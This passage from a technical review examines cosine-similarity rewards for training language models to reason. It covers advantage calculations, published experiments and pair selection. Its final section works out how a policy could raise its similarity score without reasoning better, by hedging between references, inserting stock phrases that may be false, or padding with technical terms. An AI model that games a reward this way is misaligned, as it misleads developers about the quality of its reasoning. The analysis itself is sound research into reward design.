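These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared differences by the number of answers. Some implementations divide by one less than that number, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does in its derivation. With four answers, this multiplies every advantage by √(3/4), about 0.87, and leaves their order and signs unchanged.

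### Rescaling the cosine

Cosines between explanations are often close together, so developers tend to transform them before using them as rewards. Many of these transformations have no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this for a bonus that multiplies the rewards of all correct answers in a group by the same factor. A transformation changes the advantages only if it is nonlinear, differs between answers in the group, or changes the weight of similarity relative to other rewards.

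Pappone and colleagues subtract a second cosine and multiply the result by 4:

> R = 4 [cos(g, e) − cos(g, m)]

Here g is the embedding of the generated explanation, e is the embedding of the expert's explanation, and m is the average embedding of a random set of texts from the dataset. The coefficient of 4 is meant to spread the reward from 0 to 1, and the paper reports that the reward was never negative in practice. An exact copy of the expert's explanation gets a reward of 4[1 − cos(e, m)], which is 1 if cos(e, m) is 0.75.

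The subtracted term depends on the generated text, so it doesn't drop out as a constant would. It sensibly penalises text that resembles explanations in general, but it also means that the reference no longer gets the highest possible score. In the same case, a text with a cosine of 0.95 with the reference and 0.65 with the average would get 1.2, more than an exact copy. In the jar group, the paraphrase would outscore the near-copy if its cosine with the average were more than 0.09 lower. If all four answers were equally close to the average, the subtraction and the factor of 4 would both cancel.

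Zhang and colleagues set a threshold t and stretch what lies above it. With s for the cosine,

> R = 0 if s ≤ t; otherwise R = (s − t)/(1 − t)

They set the threshold t at the minimal adequacy the policy reaches after brief supervised training on 5,000 examples, so that reinforcement learning refines passable outputs and doesn't amplify noise among poor ones. If every answer in a group falls below t, all rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question.

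Plashchinsky's reward is max(0, s)ᵃ, where s is the cosine similarity and a = 4 in all his runs. The slope of s⁴ is 0.5 at a cosine of 0.5 and 2.9 at 0.9, so the same difference in cosine changes the reward much more near the top. The fourth power widens the gap between the near-copy and the paraphrase from 0.09 to 0.25. This matters more in his PPO set-up, which only subtracts a predicted reward, than in methods that also divide by the spread of rewards in a group.

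Liu and colleagues score short descriptions of evidence, such as a facial expression, by comparing each one with its closest match among the human-verified descriptions. A cosine of at least 0.7 scores 1, a cosine from 0.5 up to 0.7 scores 0.5, and anything lower scores 0. The reward is the average score over the descriptions. These fixed bins are meant to stabilise training, since small changes in cosine within a bin don't affect the reward.

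Applied to the four jar answers as whole texts, with t set to 0.6, the transformations give these advantages:

| Reward | Correct paraphrase | Wrong near-copy | Correct, by the gas law | Wrong, off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.17 | −1.66 |
| Threshold and rescale | 0.43 | 1.18 | −0.06 | −1.55 |
| Fourth power | 0.33 | 1.31 | −0.17 | −1.46 |
| Fixed bins | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

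The threshold and the fourth power both favour the wrong near-copy more than the plain cosine does, and both turn the gas-law answer's small positive advantage negative. The bins remove the near-copy's lead but can't score it below the correct answers. No non-decreasing function of the cosine can, because the near-copy has the higher cosine.

The bins, like any fixed threshold, suit only some encoders. Liu and colleagues chose their cut-offs for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. With instructor-large, which can give even unrelated texts a cosine of 0.70, nearly every score would fall in the top bin.

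### Adding a reward for the right answer

Since no rescaling of the cosine can push down the near-copy, most designs that have a checkable answer add a correctness reward. With one point for a right final answer, the four rewards become 1.84, 0.93, 1.78 and 0.45, and the wrong near-copy now loses ground:

| Reward | Correct paraphrase | Wrong near-copy | Correct, by the gas law | Wrong, off topic |
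|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine + correctness | 1.01 | −0.55 | 0.91 | −1.37 |
| 4 × cosine + correctness | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.62 | −1.69 |
| Each normalised, then added | 1.50 | −0.01 | 1.17 | −2.66 |

The second row shows how much the weights matter. Multiplying the cosine by 4 has no effect when it is the only reward. When it is added to a correctness reward of one point, the multiplication quadruples the influence of similarity, and the wrong near-copy gets a positive advantage again. In this group, that happens at any weight above about 2.8. Pappone and colleagues add their rewards without weights, and they acknowledge that components with different numerical ranges can then influence the total unevenly. They also subtract the average, which would change the exact figures here. Liu and colleagues weight accuracy by 4 and the similarity of the evidence by 2.

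The third row follows *GDPO* (2026), which normalises each reward within the group before adding them, then rescales the sums over the whole batch (left out here). This is meant to preserve distinctions that are lost when GRPO normalises only the total. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) also normalises rewards separately, including one based on BERTScore. Separate normalisation stops a reward from counting more just because its range is wider, but it also gives similarity as much spread as correctness, so in the jar group a high cosine almost exactly makes up for a wrong answer.

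### When correctness drops out

All of this assumes a group with both right and wrong answers. Write the reward as rᵢ = cᵢ + λsᵢ, where c is correctness, s the cosine and λ its weight. If every answer is right, c is 1 throughout, and the mean reward is 1 plus λ times the mean cosine. The 1 disappears in the subtraction, leaving

> Aᵢ = λ[sᵢ − mean(s)] / [λ std(s) + ε] ≈ [sᵢ − mean(s)] / std(s)

If every answer is wrong, c is 0 for all of them, and similarity alone again determines the update. The weight λ cancels unless it is so small that λ std(s) is comparable to ε. Giving similarity a weight of 0.1 to keep its role minor therefore does not limit its influence in these groups.

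*Save Your Saturated Data* points out that a group of uniformly correct answers produces no useful advantage when correctness is the only reward. Adding similarity turns these silent groups into active ones, which can look like a benefit because no question is wasted. But what the policy learns from them depends entirely on the encoder. Suppose that all four answers about the jar end with "rises", but one copies the reference and has the molecules moving slower instead of faster:

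| Answer, all with the right conclusion | Cosine | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Valid paraphrase | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| Near-copy with "slower" for "faster" | 0.95 | 1.61 |
| Gas-law answer | 0.78 | −1.13 |
| Another valid paraphrase | 0.83 | −0.32 |

Training reinforces only one answer, and it is the only one with a false step. *GDEPO* (2026) derives that other reward terms can give a correct answer a negative advantage even in a group that mixes correct and incorrect answers. When every answer in the group is correct, at least one must get a negative advantage unless their similarities are identical.

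Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If four correct answers have cosines of 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81, the standard deviation is 0.011 and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The highest-scoring answer is reinforced more strongly than either correct answer in the mixed group, even though it is only 0.03 above the lowest, a gap that a difference in wording could easily produce.

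*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a model that learns without reference answers. The method treats the majority answer as correct and adds an auxiliary term too small to lift a minority answer's reward above a majority answer's. But when the whole group agrees, normalisation can scale this term up until the advantages have a standard deviation of about 1. The paper notes that the agreed answer may be wrong.

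How often a group's answers are all right or all wrong depends on how hard the question is for the policy. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the chance of this in a group of six is p⁶ + (1 − p)⁶, which is 3% at p = 0.5 and 53% at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1. Similarity therefore influences training most on the easiest and hardest questions. As the policy learns to answer a question reliably, the influence of similarity grows and correctness gradually stops guiding the training.

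Dropping the division by the standard deviation would reduce the problem. In the group with cosines from 0.84 to 0.81, the advantages would then run from 0.015 to −0.015, compared with 0.59 for the correct paraphrase in the mixed group. The weight λ would also take effect again. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses rewards that consist of a true value plus noise, and concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and harms when they are noisy and tightly clustered. In its experiment on tasks without checkable answers, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the outputs. That experiment used a trained reward model, not a cosine, but cosines within a group of correct answers are also likely to be noisy and tightly clustered.

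### Preference pairs and soft labels

In a group of two, GRPO's division discards everything except which answer scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) starts from such comparisons. Someone samples answers in advance, scores them, and stores pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training then minimises

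> L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π₀ is the model before this training, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, compared with where it started. The score itself doesn't appear in the formula, so there is nothing non-differentiable to work around. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also notes that the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training.

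When a model is trained on preference pairs, the score is used only to select the pairs. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe how people explain events, pairs the best and worst of several samples and requires a minimum gap between their scores. *RS-DPO* (2024) also selects pairs by the gap between their rewards. The first uses a language model as the scorer and the second uses a trained reward model, but cosine similarity could replace either.

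In the first group of jar answers, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one would make the wrong near-copy the preferred answer and the text on boiling the rejected one. Keeping every pair with a gap of more than 0.1 would give four pairs, one of which would teach the model to prefer the near-copy to the correct gas-law answer. DPO would treat that pair, with a gap of 0.15, the same as the pair with a gap of 0.48.

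Filters meant to improve the data can make this worse. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* removes near-duplicates, which it defines as texts with a ROUGE-L above 0.95. The jar reference and the copy ending in "falls" exceed that limit, so this filter would discard the only pair that differs in just the decisive word.

The cosine can also serve as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1, for a model that learns to score reasoning by itself. The closest published recipe is for verifiers, models that estimate whether a step is correct. *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (2024) trains one on step labels c obtained by simulation, with the loss

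> L = −[c log ĉ + (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ)]

where ĉ is the verifier's estimate. A whole trace is then scored by the average over its steps. If a developer used cosines as the labels, the verifier could afterwards score answers to questions that have no reference, which the cosine cannot do.

For a given label, this loss is lowest when ĉ equals c. A step with a cosine of 0.93 would therefore train the verifier to output a 93% probability that the step is correct, even if the step is false. If the verifier can't distinguish two kinds of step, its output for both is the average of their labels. This averaging may smooth out some accidents of wording, but it doesn't correct the consistently high labels given to false steps that stay close to the reference.

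## What models trained on the score have learned

When a policy answers a question correctly every time, the correctness reward no longer separates its answers, and similarity to the reference largely determines which ones GRPO reinforces. Training on the score should therefore change how a model explains its answers more than how often it is right. Pappone and colleagues found this pattern on the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Judges preferred the explanations of the model trained with a cosine reward, but that model got no more answers right than models trained with other rewards.

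Few studies of cosine-similarity rewards test reasoning. Most train models to write single words, short answers, translations, headlines or a few tokens of running text. These studies can show whether cosine similarity is a useful reward, but not whether it makes a chain of reasoning more valid.

### Explanations for the Italian medical entrance exam

Pappone and colleagues started from an Italian version of an eight-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They trained it to predict text from 28 textbooks and some lecture notes, then on exam questions from 2011 to 2024 with tutors' step-by-step explanations. The last stage was 1,000 steps of GRPO. Every GRPO run rewarded a correct final answer, the required format and a non-empty block of reasoning. The runs differed in one further reward term, which was cosine similarity with the tutor's explanation, ROUGE-L, the sum of the two,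 or a score from an LLM judge.

The test used logic, mathematics and physics questions from a benchmark for the same exam. Three language models compared pairs of anonymous explanations, and their verdicts determined the Elo ratings. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often one competitor beats the other, and the last column gives that prediction on the usual Elo scale.

| Training | Elo | Predicted wins for the cosine-trained model |
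|---|---|---|
| GRPO with cosine | 1554.4 | – |
| GRPO with cosine and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 | 52% |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507.1 | 57% |
| Textbooks only | 1503.8 | 57% |
| Textbooks and exam questions | 1484.7 | 60% |
| GRPO with LLM judge | 1480.6 | 60% |
| Baseline | 1466.8 | 62% |

The cosine-trained model has the highest rating, but it should win only 57 of 100 comparisons with the ROUGE-trained model and just over half of those with the model trained on the combined reward. The run with the LLM judge varied visibly more between repetitions than the others, so its low rating is less certain.

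In a separate comparison that included accuracy, the cosine-trained model answered 58.1% of the questions correctly. The models trained with ROUGE-L and with the LLM judge each answered 58.0% correctly, and the baseline 46.5%. The 0.1-point difference is far smaller than the sampling error, which would be about 1.6 points even on a test of 1,000 questions. The rise from 46.5% can't be attributed specifically to the cosine reward, because the other two rewards produced about the same accuracy. Training on textbooks and exam questions had also raised accuracy before any reinforcement learning.

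The test that Pappone and colleagues call out-of-domain covers the same three subjects as the training material and comes from the same exam. Its results therefore measure how well the model answers new questions of a familiar kind.

### What the similarity term added

The experiment lacks a run with only the three shared rewards, so the cosine's 47-point lead over ROUGE-L could have two causes. The cosine may have improved the explanations, or ROUGE-L may have made them worse than the shared rewards alone would have. The second has some support, because an extra reward can evidently be useless or harmful. Adding ROUGE-L to the cosine lowered the rating by 12 points, and the run with the LLM judge ended four points below the model trained only on textbooks and exam questions.

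The cosine-trained model finished 70 points above that same model. Some of this gain could come from the correctness reward, since a model that learns to reach the right answer may also explain it better. However, the three GRPO runs in the accuracy comparison ended up equally accurate, so more right answers can't explain why the judges preferred one of them, and the difference probably lies in the explanations.

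The judges gave a single verdict on logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus together, so it is hard to tell what made the explanations better. An explanation could win because it had fewer false steps, because it presented the same steps more clearly, or because it was longer, since language-model judges tend to prefer long answers.

The score subtracts similarity to the average text, so adopting a tutor's general tone raises it little. This makes it less likely that the gain is purely stylistic. To score well, the model's text has to resemble the tutor's explanation of the particular question. It could do this by using the same argument, but repeating the same terms and phrases would also raise the score.

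The paper wrongly calls its encoder, qwen3-0.6B, an "encoder-only" transformer. It is a decoder-only language model, built to generate text, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a related model trained to compare texts, is also a decoder. Although the paper names the base model and cites the report on the Qwen3 language models, it is unclear which of the two produced the rewards.

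This matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. A language model without contrastive training may produce vectors that crowd together, which raises almost every cosine. Pappone and colleagues found that cosines between explanations were generally high, so they subtracted the average. High cosines would fit the base model, but explanations on related subjects can also lie close together in a good embedding model. The mistaken label doesn't invalidate the ratings, but it does mean they are not evidence for encoder-only models as a class, even though the paper's title presents them that way.

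### Comparisons with exact matching

In the workshop paper *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*, Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2026) claim that similarity can replace an answer checker on one reasoning task. They derive their reward from supervised data, as a weighted distance between the embeddings of a label and a generated answer. They report that training with it matched reinforcement learning with access to ground-truth rewards.

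The implications of this result for reasoning depend on what the labels contain. If a label is a short final answer, the distance only has to reflect whether the output contains that answer, which is much easier than assessing a derivation. Parity would then show that the distance is a good answer checker on that task. If the labels are full solutions, parity would be more surprising, because a wrong solution can lie very close to a right one. In either case, the comparison measures task performance, so a model could match the ground-truth run and still take invalid steps. The reward is also weighted, so it differs from the plain cosine that other studies use.

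Plashchinsky reports a large advantage for the cosine over exact matching, rather than parity, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. He trained GPT-2 models with 124 million or 774 million parameters on five short tasks: mixing colours, giving antonyms, naming the category of a noun, copying a sentence, and rewriting a happy sentence as a sad one. The references came from gpt-4o-mini. One version of each model received the cosine raised to the fourth power as its reward, while the other received 1 for an output that passed a strict check, usually an exact match, and 0 otherwise. Each run had 100,000 attempts.

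Under the strict reward, the average stayed near zero on all five tasks. Under the cosine reward, it rose to about 0.7 to 0.8 for antonyms, 0.35 to 0.5 for categories, 0.6 to 0.8 for copying and 0.4 for sad sentences. But each model was scored with the reward it was trained on, and the two rewards are on different scales. An average of 0.75 for antonyms could mean that three quarters of the answers were perfect and the rest scored nothing, or that every answer was a near miss with a cosine of 0.93, since 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. Counting both models' exact matches would settle this, but the results include only training curves for the reward, the randomness of the output and the size of the policy's changes.

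The sad sentences illustrate the ambiguity. The reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the policy became almost deterministic. If all the outputs scored alike, their cosine with the references was about 0.80. Plashchinsky takes this to mean that the model quickly found a family of negative rewrites that score well. No person evaluated the output, so we don't know whether a reader would accept the rewrites as versions of the original sentences.

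The curves show one advantage of partial credit. A small model that almost never produces an exact match gets a strict reward of 0 nearly every time, so it has almost nothing to learn from. But the comparison was not neutral, because Plashchinsky weakened some of PPO's usual safeguards to let the policy respond more directly to the cosine, then used the same settings for the strict reward. The experiment also does not show that partial credit has to come from embeddings. When the task is to copy a sentence, the share of words in the right place would also provide it.

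Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made almost exactly this comparison in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*. Their method, REFINE, trains fast-weight models, which compress everything they have processed into a fixed-size memory. The model continues a passage for a few tokens at selected points where its next token is uncertain. The reward is the average cosine, position by position, between the model's own hidden vectors for its continuation and for the real one, so it needs no sentence encoder and doesn't pool the tokens into one vector.

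One study replaced the cosine with other rewards, including the share of tokens that exactly matched the real continuation, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The results are averages over 12 tasks with long inputs, such as answering questions about documents, summarising and completing code.

| Further training | LaCT-760M | DeltaNet-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Next-token prediction only | 13.5 | 15.7 |
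| REFINE, exact match | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| REFINE, exact match plus cosine | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| REFINE, negative Euclidean distance | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| REFINE, cosine | 16.9 | 17.0 |

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the cosine. The exact-match reward achieves 3.1 of the 3.4 points that REFINE gains over next-token prediction on LaCT, and 0.8 of the 1.3 points it gains on DeltaNet. The cosine adds the other 0.3 points on LaCT and 0.5 on DeltaNet. The cosine reward has the highest average on LaCT and ties for the highest on DeltaNet, but it would take repeated runs to tell gaps this small from chance.

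Unlike Plashchinsky's, this exact-match reward counts matches token by token, so a continuation with two of five tokens right scores 0.4. When both rewards give partial credit, the cosine's large advantage almost disappears. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that much of the benefit in Plashchinsky's experiment may come from having a graded reward of any kind.

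When Hwang and colleagues lengthened the continuations, the average score rose up to five tokens, then fell at seven. They suggest that the reward distinguishes good continuations from bad ones less sharply over longer stretches. When they trained models on the test prompt itself, where remembering the exact text matters more, they switched to exact matching. A reasoning trace is far longer than seven tokens, and two valid traces need not line up position by position, so the method would need changes to work for reasoning.

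### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

If a reference is available, a developer can also train the model to reproduce it token by token, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In two studies that compared the methods, fine-tuning brought the model closer to the references than rewarding similarity did, even as measured by cosine similarity. The possible advantages of the reward are in what the model retains and how it handles other tasks.

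Lins and Xu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Alignment*, used 100,000 examples from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions with short answers. Llama 3 8B generated three answers to each question, each at most 32 tokens long. Lins and Xu ranked these by the cosine similarity between their all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings and that of the reference answer, then trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. During PPO, the reward model scored the policy's answers using only the question and the answer, and there was no separate reward for correctness.

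The table shows some results when the models also received web search snippets. The most independent measure is exact match on TriviaQA, a different set of short factual questions.

| Measure, with search | Llama 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Cosine-ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, cosine × 100 | 52.03 | 64.81 | 64.26 |
| MS MARCO, ROUGE-L | 24.72 | 39.54 | 38.48 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 66.90 | 53.31 | 77.36 |
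| TruthfulQA, one correct choice | 40.88 | 36.60 | 41.37 |
| Fact and fairness checks, accuracy | 78.43 | 61.01 | 79.02 |

On the type of question it was trained on, the new method improves greatly on the original Llama 3 but does slightly worse than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes the model worse on the other tests, while the new method does not. The only one of these tests where the new method clearly improves on the original is TriviaQA, by 10.5 points with search and 2.5 without. Part of that gain may come from training on short answers, which may teach the model to leave out extra words that would make an exact match fail, but the model could also be using the search snippets better.

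The paper's most striking ratios compare the method with baselines that training had made worse. Its claim to surpass fine-tuning by up to 50 times comes from TriviaQA without search, where the exact-match score was 1.16% for the fine-tuned model, 59.63% for the new method and 57.14% for the original Llama 3. The 131.8% improvement over training with AI feedback is relative to a model whose ROUGE-L fell from 24.72 to 16.60 during training. The paper also reports the best of five trials for its generation tasks, which favours methods with variable results.

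In an ablation, Lins and Xu replaced the cosine with cross-entropy when building the reward model. ROUGE-L on MS MARCO with search was then 24.53, about the same as without training, so the choice of signal mattered. But they did not rank pairs by word overlap, the natural alternative for answers of a few words. Answers this short contain little or no written reasoning, so the results concern the choice and form of an answer.

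Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuning against reinforcement learning with a cosine reward on Tibetan–Chinese translation and Tibetan headlines. Both methods used the same data and started from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The reinforcement learning followed a short round of fine-tuning, and its reward had a second term for staying in one language. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of outputs without labels showing which model had written them, and a Chinese reading test measured how much of its earlier ability each model had kept.

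| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Cosine reward |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 0.601 | 0.452 |
| Translation: cosine with reference | 0.828 | 0.716 |
| Translation: preferred by the judge | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Translation: Chinese reading test | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Headlines: cosine with reference | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Headlines: preferred by the judge | 35.1% | 51.2% |
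| Headlines: Chinese reading test | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Translation allows some freedom of wording, but the fine-tuned model scored better on every measure of translation quality. For headlines, where many different texts can be good, the judge preferred the model trained on the cosine, even though its headlines were less like the references. As with headlines, many different explanations can be good, and Pappone and colleagues also found a gain in preference. This is modest evidence that a cosine reward can help where imitation ties a model too closely to one wording. The headline result does not show whether the reward keeps reasoning valid, because headlines contain no reasoning steps.

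Judging by the reading test, the cosine-trained translation model appears to have forgotten less than the fine-tuned one, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to rewarding meaning instead of wording. However, fine-tuning used three passes and a learning rate 40 times higher than the single pass of reinforcement learning, and gentler training of any kind may cause less forgetting. Separating the two causes would require giving the reading test to models trained with the same reinforcement learning but a different reward.

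They did train such models for translation, but the table of results reports only cosine similarity:

| Reward | Cosine with reference |
|---|---|
| Cosine + language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU + language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU + cosine + language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU + cosine | 0.231 |

As expected, the model trained on the cosine has the highest cosine. More surprisingly, adding the cosine to the BLEU and language-check rewards lowered the model's cosine from 0.638 to 0.618. Either the rewards interfere with one another or differences of this size arise by chance. Adding word overlap to the cosine gave worse results both here and in the Italian experiment, though the Italian drop was very small.

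Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer by fine-tuning each of the two translation models on 1,000 headlines. The model first trained on the cosine reached a higher cosine with the reference headlines (0.569 compared with 0.546), but the two models were almost equal on ROUGE-L (0.192 and 0.194). The advantage was again narrow, appearing only on the kind of score that the first stage had rewarded.

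### Similarity or correctness as a label

Similarity can also supply labels for a small predictor, which again raises the question of whether it is a good substitute for correctness. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) trained small classifiers called probes. Before a language model starts to answer a question, the probes use its internal vectors for that question to estimate the chance that the answer will be wrong.

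The usual label is 0 or 1, depending on whether the model's single most likely answer is right. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled ten answers and used the share that were wrong as the label. They prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same samples has a lower variance. The estimate is still rough with only ten samples. If the model would err on 40% of attempts, the share is 0.4 on average, with a standard error of about 0.15.

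The researchers tested five models with up to nine billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Probes trained on the new labels usually ranked risky questions better. On SQuAD, a set of questions about passages, the largest gain in AUROC was from 0.732 to 0.780, for Gemma-4-E2B, and the smallest was from 0.852 to 0.857, for Qwen3.5-9B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the largest gain was from 0.601 to 0.655, and two models did not improve. The error rate consistently worked better than the other soft labels they tested.

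A made-up example shows why average similarity would be a poor label for this purpose. A model answers a question about the year of the first Moon landing ten times, with "1969" six times and "1968" four times, so its error rate is 0.4. If the wrong year has a cosine of 0.95 with the reference, the average cosine is 0.98, and the estimated risk, 1 minus this average, is 0.02. On a second question, the model is right all ten times but answers in a full sentence that has a cosine of 0.80 with the one-word reference. The error rate is 0, but the estimated risk is 0.20. A probe trained on these labels would learn to rate the second question as ten times as risky as the first.

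The correctness labels still depend partly on similarity. The rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer, or if it has a ROUGE-L above 0.6 and a similarity above 0.85, as measured by a model trained on entailment. Requiring both scores limits the errors either would cause alone, but a long answer with one wrong word could still pass, and so could an answer that mentions the right name only to reject it. The test uses the same kind of rule to decide what counts as an error, so a probe that learned the rule's mistakes would not lose points for them.

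### Step validity and the missing experiment

The reinforcement-learning studies with detailed results improve different things, and each lacks a comparison that would show how much the cosine contributed.

| Study | Judged preference | Correct answers or task score | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pappone and colleagues | Higher than with ROUGE-L or a judge | Same as with ROUGE-L or a judge | The same rewards without a similarity term |
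| Plashchinsky | Not measured | No count of correct outputs | Exact matches for both models; another graded reward |
| Lins and Xu | Not measured | Higher than the original model on MS MARCO and TriviaQA, little change on the other tests | Pairs ranked by word overlap |
| Zhang and colleagues | Higher for headlines, lower for translation | Less forgetting on a reading test | The reading test for other rewards |
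| Hwang and colleagues | Not measured | 0.3 to 0.5 points above exact match | Repeated runs of each reward |

None of these results measures whether individual reasoning steps are valid. The Italian experiment comes closest, because its judges considered logical soundness, but they did not mark each step as true or false. A model might have learned to imitate tutors' explanations, including any false steps, or to avoid those steps. If readers missed the errors, the Elo ratings would look the same either way.

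A few more runs with the same training set-up could answer the question. One would use only the rewards for correctness, format and a reasoning block. Another would keep the cosine reward but compare each explanation with the reference for a different question on the same topic. If this run also improved the ratings, much of the gain would come from topic and style. A third would make one step in every reference false. If the resulting model made no more false steps than one trained on intact references, the reward would convey little information about whether steps are valid.

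Experts would then have to label the steps without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose 40% of one model's explanations contain an invalid step, compared with 30% of another's. About 360 explanations from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Labeling all 720 would take about 30 hours at two and a half minutes each, the pace of the expert annotators in ROSCOE.

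## How a model can raise the score without reasoning better

A policy can raise its similarity to a reference by arguing as the expert did, but also by avoiding a definite position, repeating phrases that experts often use, or padding its answer. We can calculate when each of these shortcuts would raise the score, but there is little direct evidence of how often models trained on cosine similarity learn them.

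### Why an unsure policy gains by hedging

The policy doesn't see the reference when it writes, so it has to guess what the expert wrote. Let u be the normalised embedding of its text and r the normalised embedding of the reference. The cosine is then u · r, and its expected value is

> E[u · r] = u · E[r] = u · m

where m is the average of the possible reference vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The expected score is highest when u points the same way as m, and the maximum is ‖m‖, the length of m.

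Suppose two references are equally likely and have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. One is an argument that the pressure in a vessel rises, and the other that it falls. A text that reproduces one of them scores 1 half the time and 0.8 the other half, for an average of 0.9. The mean of the two unit-length reference embeddings, m, has a squared length of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/4 = 0.9, so a text embedded midway between them scores √0.9, or about 0.95, whichever reference is the real one. A correctness reward would average 0.5 for a text that commits to one result and 0 for one that hedges, provided that the checker rejects answers that name no single result.

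Here are the GRPO advantages for a group with one answer of each kind:

| Answer | Cosine only | Cosine + correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to the right reference | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| Commits to the wrong reference | −1.37 | −0.84 |
| Hedges | 0.38 | −0.56 |

With the cosine alone, committing has an average advantage of −0.19, so training moves the policy towards hedging. Adding the correctness reward raises that average to 0.28 and puts hedging at a disadvantage. Even with the cosine alone, committing does better than the midway text when the policy gives one reference more than about a 74% chance of being the real one.

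All of this assumes that some text has an embedding near the midpoint m, and such a text may not exist. A text's expected score is ‖m‖ times its cosine with m, so it beats committing to one reference if its cosine with m is higher than the references' own, which is 0.95 here. If token vectors didn't depend on context, joining the two references would produce such a text when the sums of their token vectors have equal length, because the combined sum would then point toward the midpoint. In a real encoder, joining the texts changes the token vectors, and none of the studies of cosine rewards described so far tested where the embeddings of hedged texts fall.

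The two references can give the same answer and differ only in their arguments. A policy may correctly predict that the pressure in the heated jar rises, but not whether the expert argued from molecules or from the gas law. The same calculation then favours a text with some of each argument. Giving both in full would do no harm, but half of each may not form a valid argument, and the text would still earn the correctness point.

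### What rescaling and subtraction change

Raising the cosine to the fourth power, as Plashchinsky does, still gives hedging a higher average score than committing (0.81 versus 0.70). Reversing the order takes a power of about 12. The threshold that Zhang and colleagues use could also reverse it, but only if they set it above about 0.90, and many valid paraphrases would then receive no reward.

Another option is to compare a text with several references and keep only the best match. *RLNVR* (2025) does something similar for a system that writes posts. It multiplies a new post's similarity to each past post by the past post's success score, and takes the largest product. If two past posts were equally successful, copying either would earn the full reward, and a text midway between them would earn 5% less. This removes the incentive to hedge, but a copy of the most successful past post gets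 the highest possible reward.

Pappone and colleagues subtract a text's similarity to an average embedding, which works well against text that could belong to any question. Suppose explanations have an average cosine of 0.75 with that average embedding. A generic text whose embedding matches the average would score 0.75 on average under the plain cosine. Subtracting its similarity of 1 to the average and multiplying by 4, as they do, would lower the score to 4 × (0.75 − 1) = −1.

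The subtraction reduces the incentive to hedge between two references for the same question but doesn't remove it. If each reference has a cosine of 0.75 with the corpus-wide average, committing to one scores 4 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.60, while the midway text has a cosine of about 0.79 with the average and scores 0.63. Before multiplying by 4, the subtraction shrinks the advantage of hedging from 0.049 to 0.008. The average contains little that is specific to one question, so subtracting it can't penalise vagueness about that question very much.

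### Borrowed phrases, padding and repetition

Subtracting the average embedding has a similar limit with stock phrases. If every tutor begins by restating the question, the average includes this habit, so a policy gains little by copying it. But "the molecules hit the walls harder and more often" may occur in most explanations of heated gases and hardly anywhere else. A policy that adds this sentence to every gas question will usually move closer to the reference, even in some problems where the gas is cooling and the sentence is false.

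Averaging token vectors can also reward padding. In the simplified model where different tokens have vectors at right angles, suppose that no token occurs twice in a text. If M of the text's L tokens occur in a reference with K tokens, the cosine is

> M / √(L × K)

If M of a response's L tokens already match the reference, adding another token raises the expected cosine when its chance of appearing in the reference is above about M/(2L). When 16 of 20 tokens match, that threshold is 40%, so adding a term can raise the expected score even if the expert probably didn't use it. A policy could therefore gain by listing technical terms that often come up with a topic, whether or not the argument needs them. This only works up to a point, because terms below the threshold lower the expected score.

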